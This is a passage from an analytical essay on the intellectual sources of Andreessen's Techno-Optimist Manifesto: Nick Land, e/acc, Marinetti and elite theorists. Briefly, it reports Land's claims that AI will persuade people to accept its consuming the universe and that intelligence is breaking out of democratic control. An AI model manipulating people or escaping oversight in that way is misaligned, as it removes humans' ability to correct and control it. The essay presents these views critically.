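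He dismisses white nationalists, though. The essay ends with what he calls the "bionic horizon", where people can rewrite their own biology and racial quarrels become trivial. Land tells racial nationalists who worry that their grandchildren won't look like them to "think face tentacles". He quotes the biologist John H. Campbell at length, and then a website's approving summary of "Campbell's eugenics", in which small elites redesign their genes and leave the rest of *Homo sapiens* behind as a "living fossil".

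This did not reassure his opponents. According to e-flux's *Why is Nick Land still embraced by segments of the British art*, the campaign group Shut Down LD50 Gallery called his philosophy a dressed-up form of eugenics, and "eugenics" is accurate for at least the Campbell passage. The New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught, dropped him in March 2017 over tweets about Muslims and immigrants, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Land*. His views on immigration have not softened much. In an October 2025 interview with The Spectator (Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*), he described himself as a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist" who fears that mass immigration will destroy liberal societies.

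### Does the machine work for us?

Andreessen credits the term "techno-capital machine" to Land. But he claims that the machine works for us, that it is "not anti-human", and that it may even be "the most pro-human thing there is".

The journalist Max Read objected within weeks. The blog Observational Epidemiology quotes him at length in *Following up on yesterday's post* (2023). Read says that Andreessen "gets Land exactly backwards", because in Land's account techno-capital is in control and will discard people once they are no longer useful. He also says that Land's term is "techno-capital", not "techno-capital machine", and asks whether Andreessen has read Land.

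Read seems to be right about the term, though it matters little. In his 1990s essays Land writes of "technocapital", "technocapital escalation" and a "planetary technocapital singularity", but apparently not of a "techno-capital machine". He has published a lot online since then and may have used the phrase there. It is a fair paraphrase in any case, because Land writes about machines constantly and Lê, who has written a book on him, uses it to describe his view. Read himself misquotes Land's famous line as "Nothing human survives the near future".

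The larger objection is much stronger, and Land's own texts support it. In "Circuitries" he attacks the idea that technology is a set of instruments that people direct. People use gadgets, he says, but machines simply "function". Andreessen directly contradicts this in the manifesto, where he insists that people will always be the masters of technology. Lê makes the same criticism of e/acc as a whole, and groups it with the neo-Nazis who call themselves accelerationists because they hope to bring on a race war. The neo-Nazis expect a white ethnostate and e/acc expects something close to paradise, and Lê says "Both have it wrong". In a 2018 article that Collegium Wikia quotes, he had already written that others praise capitalism because it is good for humanity, while Land praises it because it makes humanity obsolete.

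Andreessen may have known this, since "not anti-human" reads like a reply to someone, most obviously Land. A writer who borrows a concept but rejects its author's conclusion should say so and explain why. Andreessen names Land only as the source of the term, so a reader who didn't know Land's work would assume the two men agree.

The manifesto offers a partial reason to expect the techno-capital machine to serve people. Firms make money by selling people things they want, so the machine has to serve human wants in order to grow. Land's theory suggests two objections. The first is that firms can also sell to other firms, and a growing share of the economy could consist of machines producing for machines. The second is that capital changes what people want or, as Land puts it in "Machinic Desire", reprograms the desires of its hosts. He repeated the second objection at a San Francisco party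 in early 2026, which The New Yorker described in *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The musician Grimes asked him whether AI would serve human ends or eat the universe, and said she felt an urge to make it stop and see beauty more. Land predicted that AI "will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

Neither reply proves that people will lose control. Shareholders, courts and governments still decide who owns the machines, and advertisers have long tried to reprogram desires, with mixed results. But Andreessen doesn't offer the argument he needs, that human wants will still direct the economy once machines can do most of the work.

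### What Land says now

Land doesn't seem to have given a public verdict on the manifesto or on e/acc. Sobchak opens the Spectator interview by mentioning that Andreessen lists Land as a patron saint, but none of Land's quoted answers mentions this. Asked whether he was optimistic, he said that optimism and pessimism are "emotional categories that don't apply here". He said of the present, "The acceleration isn't progress. It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." Matthew d'Ancona's profile *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, in The New World, says Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

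However, The New Yorker found Land thrilled after a week of meeting people in the Silicon Valley tech industry. He spoke of "holy, holy, holy capitalism" and of intelligence finally breaking out of democratic control. The New Yorker also reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher". Land thinks people exaggerate his influence. In remarks to the magazine Compact that d'Ancona quotes, he denied that his ideas had spread from Warwick to California: "That stuff is coming back to us."

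Land's conversation with Lê gives the best clue to how he might regard Andreessen. In it, he discusses some communists who want to speed capitalism up because they expect it to abolish work and set everyone free. He thinks they are wrong about where it leads, but says that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother". The same reasoning applies to Andreessen. Critics who say that Andreessen reversed Land are right about the theory, but Land himself may not care, since he thinks people's reasons for helping acceleration make no difference.

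### The physics of e/acc

@BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord gave Land's idea a different foundation. When Andreessen put them on the list in October 2023, the public didn't know who either of them was. That December, Forbes identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, and he confirmed it. Verdon runs Extropic, a start-up that designs chips that use the random jitter of electrons to do the sampling AI models need. The company showed its first hardware in October 2025. An interview with the podcast Bankless covers his e/acc beliefs, AI regulation and the company. Much less is publicly known about @bayeslord, and Lê's June 2026 essay still gives only the pseudonym.

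Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. It starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how lifelike order could arise. The theory builds on a result in statistical physics that compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse. The ratio is e^(S/k), where S is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that give off a lot of heat are therefore very unlikely to reverse. England suggested that matter which keeps receiving energy from outside may, under some conditions, drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, and that living things are an example.

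Jezos and bayeslord extend this to history. They argue that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy, that civilisation is the best means yet of capturing it, and that capitalism is the form of intelligence that makes civilisation grow. They conclude that people should help this process along.

The physics doesn't support all of this. The formula compares a process with its own reversal, so we can't use it to judge whether a large civilisation is more likely than a small one. A forest fire also dissipates energy very well. Thermodynamics gives the direction of a change but not its speed, which is a serious gap in a theory of acceleration. Even if the universe did tend towards growth, that wouldn't make growth good. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that supporters answer this objection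 by saying that nobody can win a fight against the universe. But if the outcome is certain, it hardly needs a movement to promote it. Land has the same difficulty, but he at least admits it. He told Lê that it resembles the Calvinist puzzle of how human choices can matter if God has already settled everything, which he called "notoriously unresolved".

E/acc takes from Land the belief that technology and capital form one self-improving process and that politics mostly gets in its way. It is also closer to Land than to Andreessen on the future of the species, because Jezos and bayeslord profess no special loyalty to biological humans and expect intelligence to move into other materials. Unlike Land, they value consciousness and want more of it. They argue that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be outcompeted by conscious ones, but they give no good evidence for this, and a great deal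 depends on it. In the comments on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a defender says that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, since a world with less consciousness would have less value, and that the real dispute is whether markets keep AI in line with human interests, though Land would regard that hope as sentimental.

Besides Land, the movement's ancestors include the extropians, libertarian futurists who discussed mind uploading and settling space on mailing lists in the 1990s. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter recognises in the movement "all the things we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists". Verdon's company, Extropic, has almost the same name as the extropians.

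That background helps to explain why two anonymous X accounts appear on a list with Adam Smith. Smith's work is finished, so a reader can judge it as a whole. To "read the work" of an X account is to follow it, which means joining an ongoing argument and trusting whatever the owner posts next. In October 2023, readers also could not have known that the owner of one account was starting an AI hardware company and stood to gain from the policies he promoted. The accounts would be a strange choice if the list were only a canon, but they make more sense as a greeting to the young engineers who followed them. Read thinks the whole manifesto is partly marketing of this kind, because a16z has to compete for start-ups and its rhetoric appeals to a certain sort of right-wing founder. He is guessing at the motive, but his explanation fits the inclusion of these accounts better than that of David Ricardo.

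### Borrowing the concept without the politics

Andreessen's defenders can say that a concept doesn't belong to its inventor, and Land's own career supports them. He built his theory out of *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French left-wing thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. When Lê asked whether they would have approved, Land said they had "absolutely zero authority". Others have since used Land's work just as freely. *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* (Rios, 2025) uses his early essays for a politics that the later Land would dislike. The defenders can also point out that Land worked out the theory of techno-capital almost 20 years before *The Dark Enlightenment*, and that his case against elections comes from Hoppe and Yarvin and doesn't depend on that theory.

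Some critics, by contrast, think the politics was in the concept from the start. A writer in Spike Art Magazine treats Land's rejection of democracy and of humanism as a single position, in which technology itself should rule. Lê and Land come close to saying this in their conversation, where Lê describes politics as an attempt to make the artificial intelligence called capitalism friendly, and Land agrees that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous". Land describes capitalism as something that escapes when societies fail to contain it. If he is right, and the escape is welcome, then an electorate with the power to regulate capitalism is another obstacle to that escape.

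The essays of the 1990s largely support this. Land was already calling for "ever more uninhibited marketization" in 1993 and dismissing democratic sovereignty as an empty name. The main change later was in his choice of enemies. In the 1990s he was as scornful of nations, police forces and patriarchy as he was of socialists, and he had no programme for replacing elections with shareholders. The racial theories are the easiest part to separate, because the feedback argument doesn't require them and, in his own account, the bionic horizon makes them irrelevant.

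The anti-humanism is much harder to remove. Land argues that the process runs by itself and does not need human approval. Andreessen keeps the first claim when he says that the spiral should continue forever, but denies the second. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), which calls Land the sharpest thinker of accelerationism, is more candid about the problem. It accepts that Land's arguments threaten human agency and looks for a moral view that could preserve it.

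Andreessen doesn't share Land's opposition to democracy either. He writes approvingly of the strength of liberal democracies and never suggests taking away anyone's vote. But he likens slowing AI to murder, and some voters might want to slow it. Unlike Land, he doesn't say what should happen if they do.

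## Marinetti and the charge of anti-democratic politics

Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded the Italian art movement Futurism in 1909 and helped Benito Mussolini found Fascism ten years later. Nobody else on the list has a similar record. Andreessen gives Marinetti's full name in the list at the end, so it is a little unfair to suspect Andreessen of hiding something. The suspicion was easy to form because the main text uses three of Marinetti's sentences without naming him.

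### One word changed

Marinetti published *The Futurist Manifesto* on the front page of the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* on 20 February 1909. In the English translation that Andreessen seems to have used, the seventh of its eleven points opens with "Beauty exists only in struggle" and adds that every masterpiece is aggressive. Marinetti then writes that "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", which must bow before man. Andreessen's version replaces poetry with technology.

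Andreessen calls this a paraphrase, but he changed only the one word. The blog Global Nerdy (2023) identified the passage two days after the manifesto appeared.

Replacing "poetry" with "technology" makes the sentence sound more threatening, because technology, unlike a poem, can be physically violent. But Andreessen is writing about exploring the unknown and overcoming nature, so the line, taken alone, is bombastic praise for research.

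Marinetti's other points are much worse. In point 9 he glorifies war as "the only cure for the world", along with militarism, patriotism, "the beautiful ideas which kill, and contempt for woman". In point 10 he wants to demolish museums and libraries and to fight morality and feminism. Andreessen repeats none of this, and he takes the opposite view of war. He thinks the best moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

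He does borrow more of Marinetti's tone than the one passage. Shortly before it he celebrates "the eros of the train, the car, the electric light", much as Marinetti's point 11 praises locomotives, aeroplanes and shipyards under "electric moons". Both men admire courage, aggression and leaps into the unknown. Both are impatient with the old. Andreessen counts "gerontocracy" among his enemies, and Marinetti invited younger men to throw his group in the waste-paper basket when they turned forty. (He also claimed that the oldest of them was under thirty. He was 32.)

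Marinetti and Andreessen disagree about comfort. Marinetti's car leaves its "upholstery of comfort" behind in the ditch, and he condemns "utilitarian cowardice". Andreessen defends technology mostly on utilitarian grounds, pointing to heating, air conditioning, vaccines and goods as cheap as pencils. Marinetti, who loved machines for their speed and danger, would probably have found this argument dull.

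Andreessen most likely included the passage because he wanted some of that excitement. In late 2023 he told Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that he was writing for 22-year-olds deciding whether to start a company. He said he had "amped up the feeling" to give them energy and a sense that what they were doing was moral.

### Marinetti and Mussolini

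Marinetti was a militant nationalist before Fascism existed. He campaigned for Italy to enter the First World War, fought in it and was seriously wounded in 1917. In 1918 he founded the Futurist Political Party, whose programme combined nationalism with left-wing demands, including land reform and, despite point 9 of the Futurist Manifesto, equality for women.

In March 1919 Mussolini launched the Fasci Italiani di Combattimento, the first Fascist organisation, at a meeting in Milan. Marinetti was among the founders, and his party soon merged into it. He and the trade unionist Alceste De Ambris usually get the credit for the Fascist programme of that year, which demanded votes for women, an eight-hour day and a heavy tax on capital. Fascism's early methods were less progressive. In April 1919 Marinetti joined the street fighting in Milan that ended with Futurists and former soldiers wrecking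 the offices of the Socialist newspaper *Avanti!*

Marinetti walked out of the Fascist congress in 1920 because he wanted to get rid of the monarchy and the Church's influence, while Mussolini was making peace with both. He called the new line reactionary and left politics for about three years. After returning, he dedicated a 1924 book to Mussolini, and in 1929 he accepted a seat in the regime's new Royal Academy of Italy, although he had once compared academies to cemeteries. He never achieved his main aim of making Futurism the official art of the state.

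Marinetti's defenders can point to his conduct in the late 1930s. In 1938 he persuaded Mussolini to keep a German exhibition of "degenerate art" out of Italy, after hearing that Hitler wanted to include Futurist work in it. In January 1939, two months after Italy passed its racial laws, he used a Futurist journal to attack the antisemitic campaign against modern art, and the state closed the journal. But he argued that Futurism was thoroughly Italian and had no Jews in it, so he was defending modern art more than Jews.

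Marinetti volunteered for the invasion of Ethiopia and, at 65, for the Eastern Front. He remained loyal to Mussolini until he died in December 1944, in the German puppet state that Mussolini ran in northern Italy. One of his last poems honours a unit that fought for that state. An anthology that reprints *The Foundation and Manifesto of Futurism* describes a "lifelong relationship" with Fascism, which is accurate except for the gap after 1920.

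Scholars disagree more about Futurism's politics than about Marinetti's. The liberal philosopher Benedetto Croce, an opponent of the regime, wrote in 1924 that Fascism had its origins in Futurism's readiness to take to the streets, silence opponents and break with tradition. The historian Emilio Gentile places both movements within a "modernist nationalism" whose adherents wanted Italy to be modern and powerful and had little patience with liberal institutions. Günter Berghaus, in *Futurism and Politics* (1996), gives more weight to Futurism's anarchist and left-wing roots and to the Futurists who opposed Mussolini. The Communist Antonio Gramsci praised Marinetti's followers in 1921 as revolutionaries in culture.

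All of these accounts make it hard to treat Marinetti's aggression as merely literary. In his introduction to Marinetti's *Critical Writings*, Berghaus writes that Futurism "sought to bridge the gap between art and life". In 1936, the German critic Walter Benjamin quoted Marinetti on the beauty of the war in Ethiopia as proof that Fascism turns politics into a spectacle in which people can enjoy even their own destruction.

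### Four objections

Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* made the simplest objection. It described Marinetti's part in the 1919 programme and said that since there were other Futurists to pick from, calling this one a saint "is a choice". This is a good point, because the painter Umberto Boccioni and the architect Antonio Sant'Elia loved machines as much as Marinetti did, and both died in 1916, before Fascism existed.

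Vice is much less reliable on the ideas around the manifesto. It lists Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto entrepreneur who backed effective altruism, among the leading believers in the same dogma. It also says that effective accelerationists fund AI safety groups, whose worries Andreessen attacks.

Virginia Postrel, an admirer of the manifesto and one of its 56 "patron saints", reposted it and later wrote that she had considered objecting to Marinetti's inclusion at the time. She thinks the Futurists "were better artists than they were thinkers". She dislikes Marinetti's call for war for its own sake and his wish to destroy museums, which house "the things I love best in the world". She sees him as an extreme case of the modernist urge to destroy what earlier people made instead of building on it. Her objection is that he misunderstood progress, and it doesn't depend on his ties to Mussolini. She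 doesn't accuse Andreessen of Fascist sympathies.

Andreessen mostly agrees with her about the past. He writes "We owe the past, and the future" and hopes to make earlier inventors and industrialists proud. This makes Marinetti an even stranger authority for him to use.

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein criticized Andreessen's outlook more broadly, calling it "reactionary futurism" in a column of 26 October 2023, which New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism [Starship Troopers]* (2023) reproduces at length. Klein uses "futurism" to mean excitement about the future, not the Italian movement. The reactionary part is the belief that society was once strong and brave and has gone soft. Klein thinks Andreessen wants "a kind of person, not just a kind of technology". He bases this on what Andreessen writes about strength, greatness and enemies, so his argument does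 not depend on the mention of Marinetti.

Klein concedes that the left has undervalued ambition and that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power. But he points out that Andreessen ignores the rapid progress in solar, wind and batteries, and suggests that this is because public policy helped bring it about. He also thinks Andreessen's contempt will backfire by turning the voters he insults against growth. This is more a practical warning than a charge of authoritarianism, but Klein has identified a real gap, because Andreessen spends far more effort condemning people who worry about technology than persuading them.

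In December 2026 the social theorist Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, cited Andreessen's "enthusiasm for the futurist fascism of Marinetti" as an example of "technofascism", beside Elon Musk's support for far-right parties in Europe. But Andreessen quotes a text from 1909, ten years before Fascism began, and shows no enthusiasm for what Marinetti did afterwards. Strom-Olsen (2026), in *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, makes a similar slip when he finds "the aesthetics of 1920s Italian fascism" in the manifesto. Toscano himself warns against paying too much attention to what technology investors say. He thinks the data systems that governments use for surveillance, detention and killing matter more, and that administrations of both American parties helped build them.

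### Burnham, Pareto, Nietzsche and Sesardić

One Fascist might be an accident. The suspicion grows when readers notice Vilfredo Pareto and James Burnham, the list's theorists of elite rule.

Pareto, an Italian economist, described history as a "circulation of elites", in which a ruling group weakens or shuts out newcomers until a more vigorous group replaces it. Mussolini admired him and offered him a seat in the Senate in 1923, a few months before Pareto died. Pareto had welcomed Mussolini's new government but also urged it to keep parliament and a free press.

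Burnham, an American Trotskyist who later became a conservative, made two arguments that people often confuse. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he argued that salaried managers and officials were taking control of the economy from the owners of firms. In *The Machiavellians* (1943), which draws on Pareto, he argued that the people never literally govern themselves. But he subtitled that book *Defenders of Freedom* and concluded that liberty survives only where rival elites can oppose each other in public. A reader could use this to defend elections, courts and newspapers, or to argue that his own elite may as well rule, since some elite always does.

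Andreessen was interested in the first argument before he wrote the manifesto. In *Marc Andreessen*, Patel lists managerialism among the subjects of an interview from early 2023 and quotes a reader who picked out the idea that venture capital restores "pockets of bourgeois capitalism" in a system that managers mostly run. The distinction is Burnham's, and an investor who backs founders has obvious reasons to like it. It concerns who controls companies and implies nothing about voting.

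Elite theory is more apparent in Andreessen's conversation with Pethokoukis. He said that he was criticising "our elite culture, not our mass culture", because elites set policy and can stop progress, and that he hoped to reach perhaps a dozen future Elon Musks. Some of his criticism sounds democratic, such as his complaint that officials had delayed a SpaceX rocket to protect birds when nobody had voted on the trade-off. But he seems to trust ordinary people more as customers than as voters, since he later agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that the public's views on economics are so bad that it is a miracle America has markets as free as it does.

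Friedrich Nietzsche's place on the list raises a similar difficulty. The Last Man, from the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, wants comfort and safety, and lives in a herd where "everyone is the same". Nietzsche meant this partly as an attack on democratic equality, but Andreessen uses it mainly against idleness. In a podcast he recorded about the manifesto, he describes people living on a guaranteed income as farm animals, who might spend their days with snacks, drugs and a PlayStation (StationLM has the transcript). He doesn't notice that his promise of abundance would appeal to the Last Man, or that Warhol, in his remark about Coke, praises the sameness Nietzsche despised.

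Andreessen also borrows Nietzsche's term *ressentiment*, a bitterness that turns into false values, and applies it to people who fear technology. This is the least democratic habit in the manifesto, because if opponents are suffering from a psychological condition, nobody has to answer their arguments. Still, Andreessen proposes to help them out of it, not to silence them.

Neven Sesardić, a Croatian philosopher of science, became known for *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005), a defence of research on genes and intelligence. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't by itself explain gaps between populations. If a gardener sows the same mixed seed in good and bad soil, genes may account for all the variation within each plot but none of the difference between them.

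Sesardić accepts this but argues, following the psychologist Arthur Jensen, that high heritability still makes a purely environmental explanation of a gap less likely. If heritability is 80%, environment accounts for 20% of the variance, so one standard deviation of environmental effects is only about 0.45 of a standard deviation in the trait (the square root of 0.2). For environment alone to produce a gap of one full standard deviation between two groups, their average environments would have to differ by about 2.2 environmental standard deviations, which is a lot.

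The calculation assumes that groups differ only for the same reasons that individuals within each group do. Discrimination may affect nearly everyone in one group and nobody in the other, in which case it would hardly affect heritability within either group. Average IQ scores also rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the 20th century, far too fast for genes to explain. Sesardić has also defended race as a biological category, and an extremist could use both arguments.

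There is little sign that this work put him on the list. The show notes to The Ben & Marc Show's *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* name the book Andreessen recommended to Horowitz, *When Reason Goes on Holiday*. It is about distinguished philosophers who supported foolish or brutal political causes, often Communist ones. The book suits Andreessen's attack on the ivory tower very well, though the manifesto's instruction to "Read the work of these people" covers all of a writer's books.

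### What Andreessen's defenders can say

The list's 56 names include both Marinetti and Bertrand Russell. In 1918, Marinetti was fighting in the war he had demanded, while Russell was in prison for an article opposing it. It is hard to see how Andreessen could endorse the politics of both men, so it makes more sense to suppose that he took one idea from each. People don't assume that curators who hang Futurist paintings or publishers who print Marinetti's poems want a dictatorship.

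The manifesto also contradicts Fascism on the most important points. Andreessen names authoritarianism and statism as enemies. He writes that "Technologically strong liberal democracies safeguard liberty and peace", and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Contrary to Marinetti's nationalism, he calls technology "universalist", says it doesn't care about anyone's race, religion or sex, and credits it to "a virtual United Nations of talent".

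Andreessen's remarks in October 2023 point the same way. When a listener asked how he and Horowitz could oppose the state yet support putting America first, Horowitz answered that he was against communism and an overly powerful public sector. Andreessen suggested broadening this to "anti authoritarian", and Horowitz agreed. Andreessen also said that the Nazis, like the communists, wrongly expected citizens to work out of love for millions of strangers. He was uneasy about copying the Manhattan Project because it might require a more militarised society, a concern Marinetti is unlikely to have shared.

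The defence is strong against the charge of Fascism but weaker against the charge of impatience with democracy. Both men use "authoritarianism" mainly to mean state power, so their objection to it doesn't cover what companies or investors might do with their own power. It also doesn't settle what should happen when voters want to slow technology down.

Andreessen doesn't seem to have answered the criticism of Marinetti at all. In the podcast, he and Horowitz replied to a TechCrunch writer who had asked when Andreessen last spoke to a poor person. Horowitz pointed out that Andreessen grew up without money in a small Wisconsin town, and Andreessen called the article a "luxury belief", meaning a view that harms people poorer than those who hold it. When Pethokoukis complained about Klein's column, Andreessen called Klein very smart and said he kept coming close to the truth without reaching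 it, but he didn't discuss the word "reactionary". He said he had tried to make the manifesto bipartisan and that people could read it as "Clinton-Gore economic policy". Patel published counterarguments, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter.

Andreessen's silence on Marinetti doesn't prove much. He may have thought the charge too silly to answer, or preferred not to draw attention to it. Still, in three years he has not written the single sentence that would have settled what he meant.

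### After 2023

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz announced they were backing Donald Trump. They said they would support any candidate who favoured their "little tech" agenda for start-ups, and complained about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. That December Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with policy. He also helped recruit people for the new administration.

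Critics took this as confirmation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Fascism For First Time Founders* (2025), described a "neoreactionary view" spreading among investors that start-ups need to side with Trump to succeed. He named Andreessen and Peter Thiel as unsurprising adherents. In June 2026 Masnick shifted his emphasis, arguing that Andreessen and his business partner had wanted access and power, and that the most revealing part of their 2024 explanation was how offended they were that Biden wouldn't meet them. If so, they behaved much as business lobbyists usually do, and Andreessen could have come to support Trump without the influence of Marinetti or Burnham.

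Andreessen did not reject elections by supporting a candidate who won one, but he chose Trump knowing that Trump had tried to overturn his 2020 defeat. At the least, he considered that danger less important than the technology policies he wanted. His universalism also looks weaker since *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 on private messages in which he argued that diversity programmes and immigration had together shut the children of Trump voters out of higher education and corporate jobs.

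Andreessen's endorsement of Trump cannot establish what he meant by a list he published nine months earlier. He had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, so his politics could change a great deal. He told Weiss that he made his decision because of meetings with Biden officials about AI in May 2024, seven months after the manifesto. His account may be self-serving, but anyone who explains his choice by the list also has to explain why other technology investors made the same choice without quoting any Futurists. The Patel interview is better evidence about the list because it came earlier and Andreessen used Burnham in it to explain how companies work.
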